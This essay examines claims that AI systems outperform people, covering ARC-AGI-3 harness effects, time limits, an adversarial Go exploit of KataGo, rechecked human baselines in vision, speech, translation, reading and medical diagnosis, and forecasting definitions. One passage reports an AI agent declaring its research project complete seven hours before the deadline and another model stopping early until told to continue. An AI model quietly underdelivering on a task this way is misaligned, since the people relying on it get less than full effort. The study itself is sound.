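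The benchmark also counts how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize first compared AI with the second-best person on each level, but switched to the median among people who completed the level because a single lucky run could set that baseline. The median excludes people who gave up or got stuck, so AI is compared only with successful players.

AI passed this mark within six months. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

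Its best run cost about $19,000. That run used at most 110 games, all outside the public set, so each game cost at least $170. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. ARC Prize notes that most of this fee pays for a person's time. Electricity equal to the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The human cost is therefore about 19,000 times higher when it is based on wages rather than energy.

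### The same model with different software

Astra's results also depended on its harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Another harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

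The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) overstates the harness's role, because a harness can only help a model use abilities it already has. Still, the effect is large and not limited to Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning.

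The choice of harness can also change which AI is ahead. In the December results Faisal reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

ARC Prize reports both kinds of result and defends the standard harness as the same minimal test for every company's model. That is a good reason to use it for comparing models with each other, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago without writing it down. A third harness let Astra write and run its own programs. The people had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the results from this harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

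### How long the clock runs

As in the hypothetical contract-checking test, a time limit can determine whether people or AI systems do better even when both get the same limit, because they use extra time differently.

An AI system's score can depend heavily on how much time it is given. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could write training material for other models. One agent scored 0.184 in 45 minutes and 0.541 in 180 minutes. If a group of engineers had scored 0.35 (an invented figure), the agent would have lost to them with the shorter limit and beaten them with the longer one.

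Time limits also affect how AI systems compare with one another. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested AI systems on 26 engineering tasks and found that Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The Claude models gained more as the limit grew.

In a trial on five of the tasks, two AI models made either one full-length run or two half-length runs, of which the better counted. The better half-length run didn't beat the full-length run on any task. A system that does well by making many quick attempts, as o3 did on ARC-AGI, may therefore do worse on work that needs one long effort.

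Some agents don't use all the time they have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, when a human researcher might have kept improving the paper until the end. On another benchmark, the testers told GPT-5.5 to continue every time it stopped early. These reminders give a better idea of what the model can do, but a person who needed them would not seem very independent.

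These three works show that an AI system's score can depend heavily on the time limit, so beating people at one limit is weak evidence about how the system would compare with them at another. None of the works compares the agents with people at different time limits.

### Simplified games

Early victories in computer games often came with restrictions that headlines left out. In 2019 an OpenAI system beat OG, the world champions at the five-a-side game Dota 2, and won more than 99% of its games against the public. But players could choose from only a small part of the game's heroes. Much of the skill in Dota 2 is knowing how the heroes work together and against each other, so the match showed that the system could beat the champions at a reduced version of the game.

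DeepMind's AlphaStar had other advantages when it beat the professional StarCraft II player Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in matches that DeepMind revealed in January 2019. The matches used a single map, and both sides played the same race, one of three in the game. AlphaStar could also take in everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around to see it. A version of AlphaStar that had to control a camera then lost a live game to Komincz.

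### Superhuman programs that lose to a trick

An AI system can beat the world's best Go players under the full rules and still have a weakness that people can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They had it play KataGo repeatedly so that it would learn to beat that one opponent, not to play Go well in general.

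Under the scoring rules that computer programs use, Wang and colleagues' first version fooled KataGo into passing and ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. A simple ban on early passing stopped the trick completely, so they trained a second version against KataGo with the ban in place.

The second version gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects its mistake only one move before the capture. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games at a setting where Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than any person. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

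People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it by studying the program's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

The attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, yet amateurs beat the attacking program. This is a problem for any definition that gives each player one score and subtracts, as *a* − *h* > *t* does, because no set of scores fits all four results. The results also make Burden's hypothetical chess program, which defeats the world champion but loses to an amateur, more plausible.

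KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original attack then failed in all 50 games against one updated version. But after further training, the attacking program won 47% of games against that version at a strong setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and broke all of them:

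- **More training on known attacks.** A new attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones, won 91% of games against the strongest version from the end of 2023. Another won 56% against a version from May 2024, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final defender usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds, but a newly trained one won 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's training computation. The defender did better when it searched more.
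- **A different type of neural network.** The ring trick worked on that as well.

The defences made attacks harder, but Tseng and colleagues point out that the variations that confused KataGo made little difference to people, who can easily teach a novice to defend against them.

KataGo is arguably still superhuman, since it plays far better than people on average and its weaknesses are rare. Tseng and colleagues still call such programs "extremely superhuman". The attackers also had an unusual advantage because they could study an unchanging copy of KataGo as much as they liked. A human champion would probably become suspicious after losing the same way a few times.

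This reply seems right about average play, but average play isn't always what matters. Someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games can ignore the ring trick, but a bank can't ignore a similar flaw in its fraud detector, because criminals will look for it and use it repeatedly. For such systems, it would help to report both the strongest opponent the system usually beats and the weakest opponent that usually beats it.

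### One model, several verdicts

Changing one term of the comparison changes whether GPT-6 Astra does better than people on ARC-AGI-3. The top row shows the case most favourable to the model, in which it uses the Provider Adapter with no limit on cost and is compared with the median successful player.

| Change | Result | Does Astra outperform people? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels | Yes |
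| Use the standard harness | 62.7%, where 100% means matching the median on every level | No |
| Allow no more money per game than a person received | Over $150 a game for Astra, under $18 for a person | No |
| Count a game as solved if anyone on the human panel finished it | People solve 100% of games | No, it can only draw |
| Ask about open-ended work instead of games with fixed rules | ARC-AGI-3 does not test this | Unknown |

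## What happened when claims of beating humans were checked?

Researchers who rechecked well-known claims of beating humans usually found fault with the human score and rarely disputed the machine's. The human score sometimes came from a single person, sometimes from badly paid crowdworkers, and sometimes from experts working without the help they would have in their jobs. Some of the claims came true later, when better systems beat a fairer human baseline.

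### Pictures: one annotator, then five

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, from laptops to breeds of terrier. In its yearly contest, a program could make five guesses per picture, and it was marked wrong only if none matched the official label. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their program had an error rate of 4.94% and was the first to beat the human rate of 5.1%.

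That human error rate came from one person. The contest's organisers had tried two annotators. The first practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The second labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Kaiming He and colleagues used the better score, which was the fairer choice. But one person's result on 1,500 pictures could easily be off by a percentage point, and the program's lead was 0.16 points. The annotator also made mistakes that had little to do with seeing, such as forgetting that a category was on the list.

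The paper warned that its result did not mean that machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that programs still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects.

The official labels were also a problem. Many photographs show several things but carry one label, so a program can correctly name something in the picture and still be marked wrong. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people judged every label that might fit each of 50,000 pictures. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and left the other 3,163, about 6%, with no valid label.

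Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues ran a fuller comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They trained five people for the task and accepted every correct label, not only the official one. Only the newest programs, from 2020, matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, people still led the best program by about 4 percentage points. On a new set of pictures, collected by other researchers in the same way as the original set, the lead was about 10 points. People did equally well on both sets, but every program did worse on the new one, so the programs' scores on the original pictures somewhat overstated their ability.

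If the standard is the best trained person, the 2015 claim came about five years early. Programs have kept improving, and their remaining errors have become hard to interpret. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) used expert labellers to review these errors. According to a summary in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), nearly half of the apparent errors were valid alternative labels, but about 40% were mistakes that human reviewers could readily spot. A program can therefore make the same number of errors as people and still make some that no attentive person would.

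### Telephone calls: two estimates of human error

In October 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system transcribed telephone calls as well as professionals. They tested it on Switchboard, a standard set of recordings in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, another standard set in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken.

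This was a better comparison than the ImageNet one because Microsoft paid for a new test of professional transcribers on the same recordings. One person transcribed each call and a second corrected the transcript, as in the company's ordinary commercial work.

Five months later, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM repeated the human part of the experiment for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Three people transcribed the speech independently, a fourth checked the transcripts, and the team reported the best of the three results.

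| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Professionals, as Microsoft measured them | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Professionals, as IBM measured them | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's system made slightly more errors than IBM's transcribers on the calls between strangers and about 60% more on the family calls. IBM, as a competitor, had a reason to want a harder target, but it reported that its own system missed that target too.

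Microsoft measured what a customer gets from a transcription service, and IBM measured something closer to what a careful professional can do, so neither estimate is simply the correct one. Microsoft's claim was true by its own measure and false by IBM's, and "human parity" could refer to either.

In August 2017 Microsoft reported a new system with an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to IBM's human figure. So on that half of the test, the claim became true less than a year after it was made. The family calls in the other half were harder for machines, partly because most of the speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the recordings that researchers use to train such systems. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but results on 1990s landline calls between Americans are weak evidence of how well it handles a noisy meeting or a strong accent.

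### Translation: sentences and whole articles

Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft made a similar claim about translation in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018). They defined parity in a measurable way, which was unusual at the time. A system reaches parity if people's quality scores for its translations do not differ statistically significantly from their scores for human translations of the same texts. Bilingual crowdworkers scored the translations one sentence at a time, and the system met this standard.

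The definition is easier to meet in a small or careless study, because noisy ratings hide real differences. But Microsoft also published the translations, so other researchers could rerun the comparison with different judges.

*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested a claim that machine translation had matched human translation, using professional translators as judges. When the judges compared single sentences for accuracy, they chose the machine's version about half the time and the human one about four times in ten, a gap too small to show a real preference. When they compared whole articles for accuracy, they chose the human version just over half the time and the machine's little more than a third of the time. For fluency, they preferred the human version in both single sentences and whole articles.

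The reason is that the system translated each sentence separately, so it could give the same organisation two different names in neighbouring paragraphs. A judge who saw one sentence at a time would not notice.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found another problem with the source texts. Half of the "Chinese" news in the test was originally written in English and translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and easier to translate back into English. On the articles originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did.

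The system described in the claim lost to human translators when it was tested under better conditions, and so did later systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark every error in entries to the 2020 machine translation contest, with the surrounding text in view. The resulting ranking clearly favoured the human translations and differed substantially from the one crowdworkers had produced.

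Today's language models translate much better than those systems and can process a whole document at once, which removes the fault that Läubli and colleagues found. They probably match working professionals on ordinary news between major languages, but we can't safely assume the same for literature or for languages with little written text.

### Reading tests: what the human scores were made of

Unlike the earlier checks, which each examined one claim, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined claims across natural language understanding (NLU), the part of AI research that tests whether programs grasp what a text means.

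By then, people ranked well below the top AI systems on public language leaderboards. They were 23rd on GLUE, a set of English language tasks, and 8th on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. On SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, they were 30th. Many researchers described the top systems as superhuman.

For each of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, the table shows the human score, the highest score among the five best systems, and the share of test items that people answered.

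| Task | Best AI | People | AI's lead | Share of items people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 92.4 | 89.0 | +3.4 | 3% |
| CB (is the speaker committed to a statement?) | 98.6 | 95.8 | +2.8 | 40% |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 99.4 | 100.0 | −0.6 | 20% |
| MultiRC (questions that need several sentences) | 89.6 | 81.8 | +7.8 | 100% |
| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a news summary) | 96.4 | 91.7 | +4.7 | 100% |
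| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 96.0 | 93.6 | +2.4 | 17% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 77.7 | 80.0 | −2.3 | 21% |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 98.6 | 100.0 | −1.4 | 100% |
| AX-g (pronouns and gender bias) | 100.0 | 99.3 | +0.7 | 28% |
| AX-b (a wide range of inferences) | 72.9 | 76.6 | −3.7 | 9% |

The systems outscored people on six of the ten tasks. But on seven of the ten, people answered only a sample of the items, while the systems answered all of them. BoolQ is the most extreme case, with 100 human answers for 3,245 questions. A random sample isn't biased, but one this small gives only a rough estimate of the human score, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that a system is better than people.

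This objection doesn't apply to ReCoRD and MultiRC, where people did the full test and the machines had their largest leads. For these two, Declerck and colleagues point to low pay. The crowdworkers on ReCoRD earned about $3.60 an hour, against $23.75 for those on the six tasks that SuperGLUE's makers tested themselves. The rate for MultiRC is unknown. People got 18.2% of its answers wrong, although they only had to mark each one true or false. Nobody reran the task at a decent wage, so low pay is a plausible but untested explanation.

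Some of those human "errors" were correct answers marked wrong. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is yes. The answer key for one MultiRC question marks "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. For another, about an art collector who died at 81, it marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" correct but "81" incorrect.

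Anyone who reads such a passage correctly loses the point, but a program can get it because it has trained on thousands of examples from the same source and may have learned patterns in them. In CB, a statement usually counts as true if its exact words appear in the passage, and as false if they follow a phrase like "don't think". A program can earn points by following this rule, even though a statement isn't false just because someone doesn't think it's true.

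Nangia and Bowman, in a 2019 study that Declerck and colleagues describe, compared people and AI systems on only the GLUE items where five human annotators all agreed. On these items, people's scores rose relative to the systems' by more than three points on average. On some tasks the systems did worse on these items than on the full test, which suggests they may have learned the quirks of a flawed answer key rather than how to read.

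For WiC, the authors ran a small experiment at a conference in Copenhagen, asking 25 participants whether a word had the same meaning in both sentences of six pairs. One pair was "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work". According to the answer key, "fall" has the same meaning in both. Seventeen people disagreed and seven agreed. The majority contradicted the key on three of the six pairs. Six items are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why 80% might be close to the highest score anyone could honestly get.

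SQuAD's human baseline had a different flaw. In January 2018, programs from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly beat the human score of 82.3% on its first version, and news outlets announced that machines could now read better than people. The human score came from checking whether one crowdworker's answer to each question matched other crowdworkers' answers word for word. Two people who understood a paragraph equally well could fail to match if one highlighted "in 1066" and the other "1066". The score measured how often people choose the same words, and Declerck and colleagues think it probably underestimated human ability. The workers earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions every two minutes.

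The second version, SQuAD 2.0, set its human baseline by majority vote over nearly five answers per question and gave people a minute for each question. The best systems led humans by 4.1 points in exact matches on this version, compared with 8.3 on the first. The two versions have different questions, so we can't attribute all of the smaller gap to the better human baseline.

High scores also dropped sharply when researchers changed the test a little, as in several examples collected by Declerck and colleagues. On one set of questions, BART, a language model from 2019, got 76% right when the questions had appeared in its training data, but under 2% when neither the question nor the answer had. Some programs could often determine whether a conclusion followed from a premise without being given the premise, because crowdworkers who had to invent false conclusions tended to use words like "not".

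The paper also makes a weaker argument, that people can explain their answers and a system should do so too before anyone calls it superhuman. Explanations would help researchers catch programs that are right for the wrong reasons. But a chess engine is superhuman at chess even though it can't explain its moves in words.

Some of the flaws favoured the humans. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score came from a majority vote of five people, which is likely to score higher than the average voter. The WiC task averaged individual scores instead, so "human performance" had two meanings within one benchmark.

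The paper finds no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but it adds that "we cannot even claim the opposite, namely that humans are still better". The comparisons were too flawed to show which was better, so people who cite the paper as proof that humans were ahead are misreading it.

In early 2023 the systems at the top of these rankings were specialized systems trained on the benchmarks' own examples. ChatGPT, without such training, scored 58.0 on COPA, where people scored 100. The paper also listed tests on which people still led by a wide margin. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, people scored 87% and the best system scored 54.2%. General-purpose models have long since closed those gaps and passed the level of such exercises, but SuperGLUE and SQuAD are too saturated, and their answer keys too unreliable, to measure by how much.

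### Medical images: about four experts per study

In medicine, AI is compared with trained professionals, which should make claims more reliable. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, a review of studies that compared deep-learning programs with clinicians on medical images. They found 81 such studies, not counting a handful of randomised trials, most of them unfinished. According to the abstracts, the AI did at least as well as the clinicians in 61 of the 81.

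The studies compared AI with a median of four experts, so CheXNet, with four radiologists, was typical. Only nine of the 81 studies collected cases as patients came in, rather than from an archive, and only six tested the program in a real clinical setting. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 studies to be at high risk of bias. Outsiders could rarely repeat the work, because 95% of the studies did not make their data fully available and 93% did not share their code.

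The review did not retest any of the programs, so it doesn't show how many of the 61 abstracts were wrong. But sixty studies that each compare a program with four doctors on archived images share the same weaknesses, so counting how many agree makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### A preprint that dropped "superhuman" on publication

In December 2024, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models on written cases and reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment" in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. *Science* published the work on April 30, 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, without "Superhuman" in the title.

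The abstract changed in the same way. In the preprint, the model "displayed superhuman diagnostic and reasoning abilities". In *Science* it "outperformed physician baselines". The results had barely moved in between, so new evidence doesn't explain the change. Reviewers or editors may have asked for it. Either way the new wording is better, because it directs the reader to the baselines, and those varied a lot from one experiment to the next:

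- **Hard published cases.** The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On 101 of the cases it beat an earlier human baseline.
- **Written reasoning.** On 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, the model got a perfect score for documenting its reasoning 78 times out of 80. Senior physicians did so 28 times out of 80.
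- **Treatment decisions.** On five cases the model's median score was 89%. Physicians with their usual resources had scored 34% in an earlier study, and physicians who could consult GPT-4 had scored 41%.
- **Unpublished diagnostic cases.** On six cases the model's median was 97% and the physicians' was 74%. With so few cases, this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).
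- **Estimating probabilities.** The comparison group was 553 practitioners. The model did about as well as the older GPT-4, and its estimates varied much less than the clinicians' did.

The published abstract still says that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments", which slightly overstates the results. The six-case result is one exception, and the model was also not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Brodeur and colleagues list both results among their limitations, but the reason they give is that the model did not clearly improve on earlier models in those tests.

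The treatment result has the widest gap and has drawn the most specific criticism. A letter that allenlimd reproduces in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* argues that the 55-point difference "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". One reason for caution is that graders award points for each item on a rubric, so a model that writes down everything relevant will get more points than a doctor who notes only what they would do next.

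The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two senior physicians each gave a diagnosis at three moments, using only the text available at the time. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them, and they could hardly ever tell. The percentages are easier to judge as numbers of patients whose diagnosis was right or very close:

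| Stage | AI (o1) | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 51 of 76 | 42 | 38 |
| First examination by a doctor | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 | 60 | 53 |

The model was furthest ahead at triage, when the least information was available. By the time patients were admitted to the hospital, it led the better physician by two patients. "It works for making diagnoses in the real world," Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

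That description fits the data, which came unedited from hospital records. But this experiment had only two physicians, and the hundreds mentioned in the paper's abstract took part in the other experiments. Like the model, these two worked from text alone and could not see or hear the patient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objected to a press release about "emergency room decisions". The task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to manage patients in real time.

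A study in *JAMA Network Open* that same month had less favorable results for similar models. Researchers tested 21 of them on 29 standard cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The models were accurate at naming the final diagnosis but much weaker at listing the possibilities beforehand, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). The two findings are compatible because medical students graded the second set of models against a reference manual, and a model can fall well short of the manual while still outperforming doctors.

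o1 mostly beat the physicians in the study, but "superhuman" was the wrong word in 2024, because beating two doctors in one hospital is little evidence that a model could beat the best diagnostician alive. o1 is now an old model, and current systems would probably score higher on the same cases.

### Microsoft's virtual panel, with and without textbooks

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that works more like a consultation than most diagnostic exams, which present the whole case at once. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The player, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the real doctors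 never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was a poor choice.

Another model, the Judge, marks the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a mark of four or more counts as correct. Physicians checked both the Gatekeeper and the Judge. They flagged eight of 508 Gatekeeper replies as possibly inappropriate, and when they disagreed with the Judge's marks, it was usually because the marks were too strict.

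Microsoft's own entry, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and another vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.

| Player (2025 version) | Correct | Estimated cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
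| o3 with MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Nearly all of the accuracy came from o3 itself. The panel mainly saved money, reaching about the same score for less than a third of the cost.

Microsoft presented this as AI being four times as accurate as experienced doctors. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that the 21 physicians were all generalists and that Microsoft's rules barred them from consulting search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Few doctors would try to solve a baffling case from memory. The restriction on textbooks also favored the AI, because a language model has already learned from textbooks in training.

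The version that *Science* published in October 2026 partly fixed this. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO got 83% of the cases right, physicians without reference materials got 22%, and physicians with textbooks and internet search got 36%. Reference materials therefore cut the gap from 61 points to 47, and the AI's score went from nearly four times the physicians' score to 2.3 times. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used the fairer comparison and reported that the AI was "more than twice as accurate".

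Unlike the speech and translation claims, this one still held when tested against a stronger baseline. None of the small faults in the set-up is large enough to explain the gap, either.

The result still compares MAI-DxO only with generalists who work alone. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and that the study did not include them. Each case has an official answer only because doctors, with specialists, laboratories and as much time as they needed, eventually established it. The test counts their diagnosis as correct, so MAI-DxO cannot be more accurate than they were and can only reach the answer sooner or more cheaply.

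The *New England Journal* also picks its cases because they are puzzling. A system could excel at them and still order too many tests for a patient with an ordinary cold. The *Science* study also included cases from US emergency admissions, where the lead was smaller, at 80% against 47%. On the *SDBench* project's web page, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe a set of cases from anonymised hospital records as closer in form to discharge summaries, which hospitals write after answering the main questions.

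Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, called the result an important step towards medical "superintelligence". According to 박, the company has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that supplied Brodeur's emergency cases.

### Which claims were wrong, and which were early?

A claim of beating humans was early, rather than simply wrong, only if a later system passes the test the first one should have faced. Speech recognition on Switchboard is the clearest example, and ImageNet is another. The 2018 translation claim was wrong about the system it described, and the reading claims relied on human baselines too poor to show whether they were right.

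| Claim | When someone made it | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 2015 | Unproven: a 0.16-point lead over one annotator | Level with the best of five trained people by 2020 |
| Telephone speech, 2016 | Wrong against careful transcribers | Level on strangers' calls by August 2017 |
| Chinese–English news, 2018 | Wrong when professionals judged whole articles | Probably level on ordinary news in major languages |
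| SQuAD and SuperGLUE, 2018–2023 | Undecided | Tests saturated, answer keys unreliable |
| o1 "superhuman" at clinical reasoning, 2024 | Too strong: ahead of most of its physician baselines | Newer models are probably further ahead |
| MAI-DxO, 2025 | Right about generalists without books | Right about generalists with books; specialists and teams untested |

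## What goes wrong when forecasts, headlines and policy rely on such words?

Words like "superhuman" and "AGI" cause four problems in forecasts, headlines and laws. A yes-or-no label hides how far ahead a system is and whether it is still improving. People can't compare results from different years if the comparison group has changed. Nobody can score a forecast that doesn't specify how to decide whether it came true. Readers often take a high score on one test as evidence of a general ability. Loose words also have advantages, especially for discussing systems that don't exist yet.

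### A narrow win and a rout get the same label

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and a year later AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0. A newspaper could have called both programs superhuman at Go, and a reader who saw only that word would have missed the enormous improvement between them. The word can also describe a tiny lead, as when Microsoft's image program beat one annotator by 0.16 points in 2015.

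The label only shows whether *a* − *h* is greater than *t*. Suppose an AI system trails a comparison group by 9 points in its first year, then leads by 1, 12 and 40 points in the next three years. If any lead counts, the label changes from "no" to "yes" in the second year and stays there. The headlines probably appear that year, when the lead is smallest and most likely to be a fluke.

Rules that depend on the label have the same weakness. A law about "superhuman hacking" would apply equally to a program that finds slightly more security flaws than the best experts and to one whose attacks no expert could understand, though the two programs would need very different precautions.

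Adding a number to a word like "superintelligence" helps only if the number refers to a scale. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning about superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". One runner can be twice as fast as another because speed has a unit and a true zero, but intelligence has no such scale. An IQ score only places a person relative to a population, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Wang's worry that people would lose control doesn't depend on the figure, but nobody could check whether a system was 1,000 times smarter than people rather than 100 times.

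### Comparison groups that change between years

In 2025 Microsoft presented its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, as four times as accurate as experienced doctors, and in 2026 Reuters called it "more than twice as accurate". The gap had narrowed mainly because the later comparison let doctors use textbooks and the internet, but someone who saw only those two claims might think that doctors were catching up.

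Surveys of experts have changed their comparison groups too. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). AI Impacts later used a much higher standard, under which machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

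Two smaller groups of forecasters have used other definitions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the median date from its previous survey, which asked when AI would be better than humans at every cognitive task. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considered AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters on the panel are people with an excellent record of predicting events.

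| Survey | What AI has to do | Median or even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Every cognitive task, better than humans | 2030 |
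| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than 90th-percentile professionals | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (if it happens this century) |

Both the definitions and the people surveyed changed between these forecasts, so most of the apparent change in experts' scepticism after 2013 (more, then much less, then more again) is meaningless. Only 29 of the 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

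The three AI Impacts surveys used the same wording, so the fall in the forecast from 2060 to 2047 is much better evidence that opinions changed. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar views.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, fixed the comparison group more firmly by asking when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The date matters because workers change. If most translators now use AI, the median translator may produce much better work than in 2019, and a system that beats the median translator of 2019 might not beat today's. The survey kept the older wording for people who had answered it before, so that their new and old answers would be comparable.

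### Two descriptions of full automation, 69 years apart

Forecasts of nearly the same event can differ by decades, even within one survey. In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when every occupation is "fully automatable", meaning that someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people.

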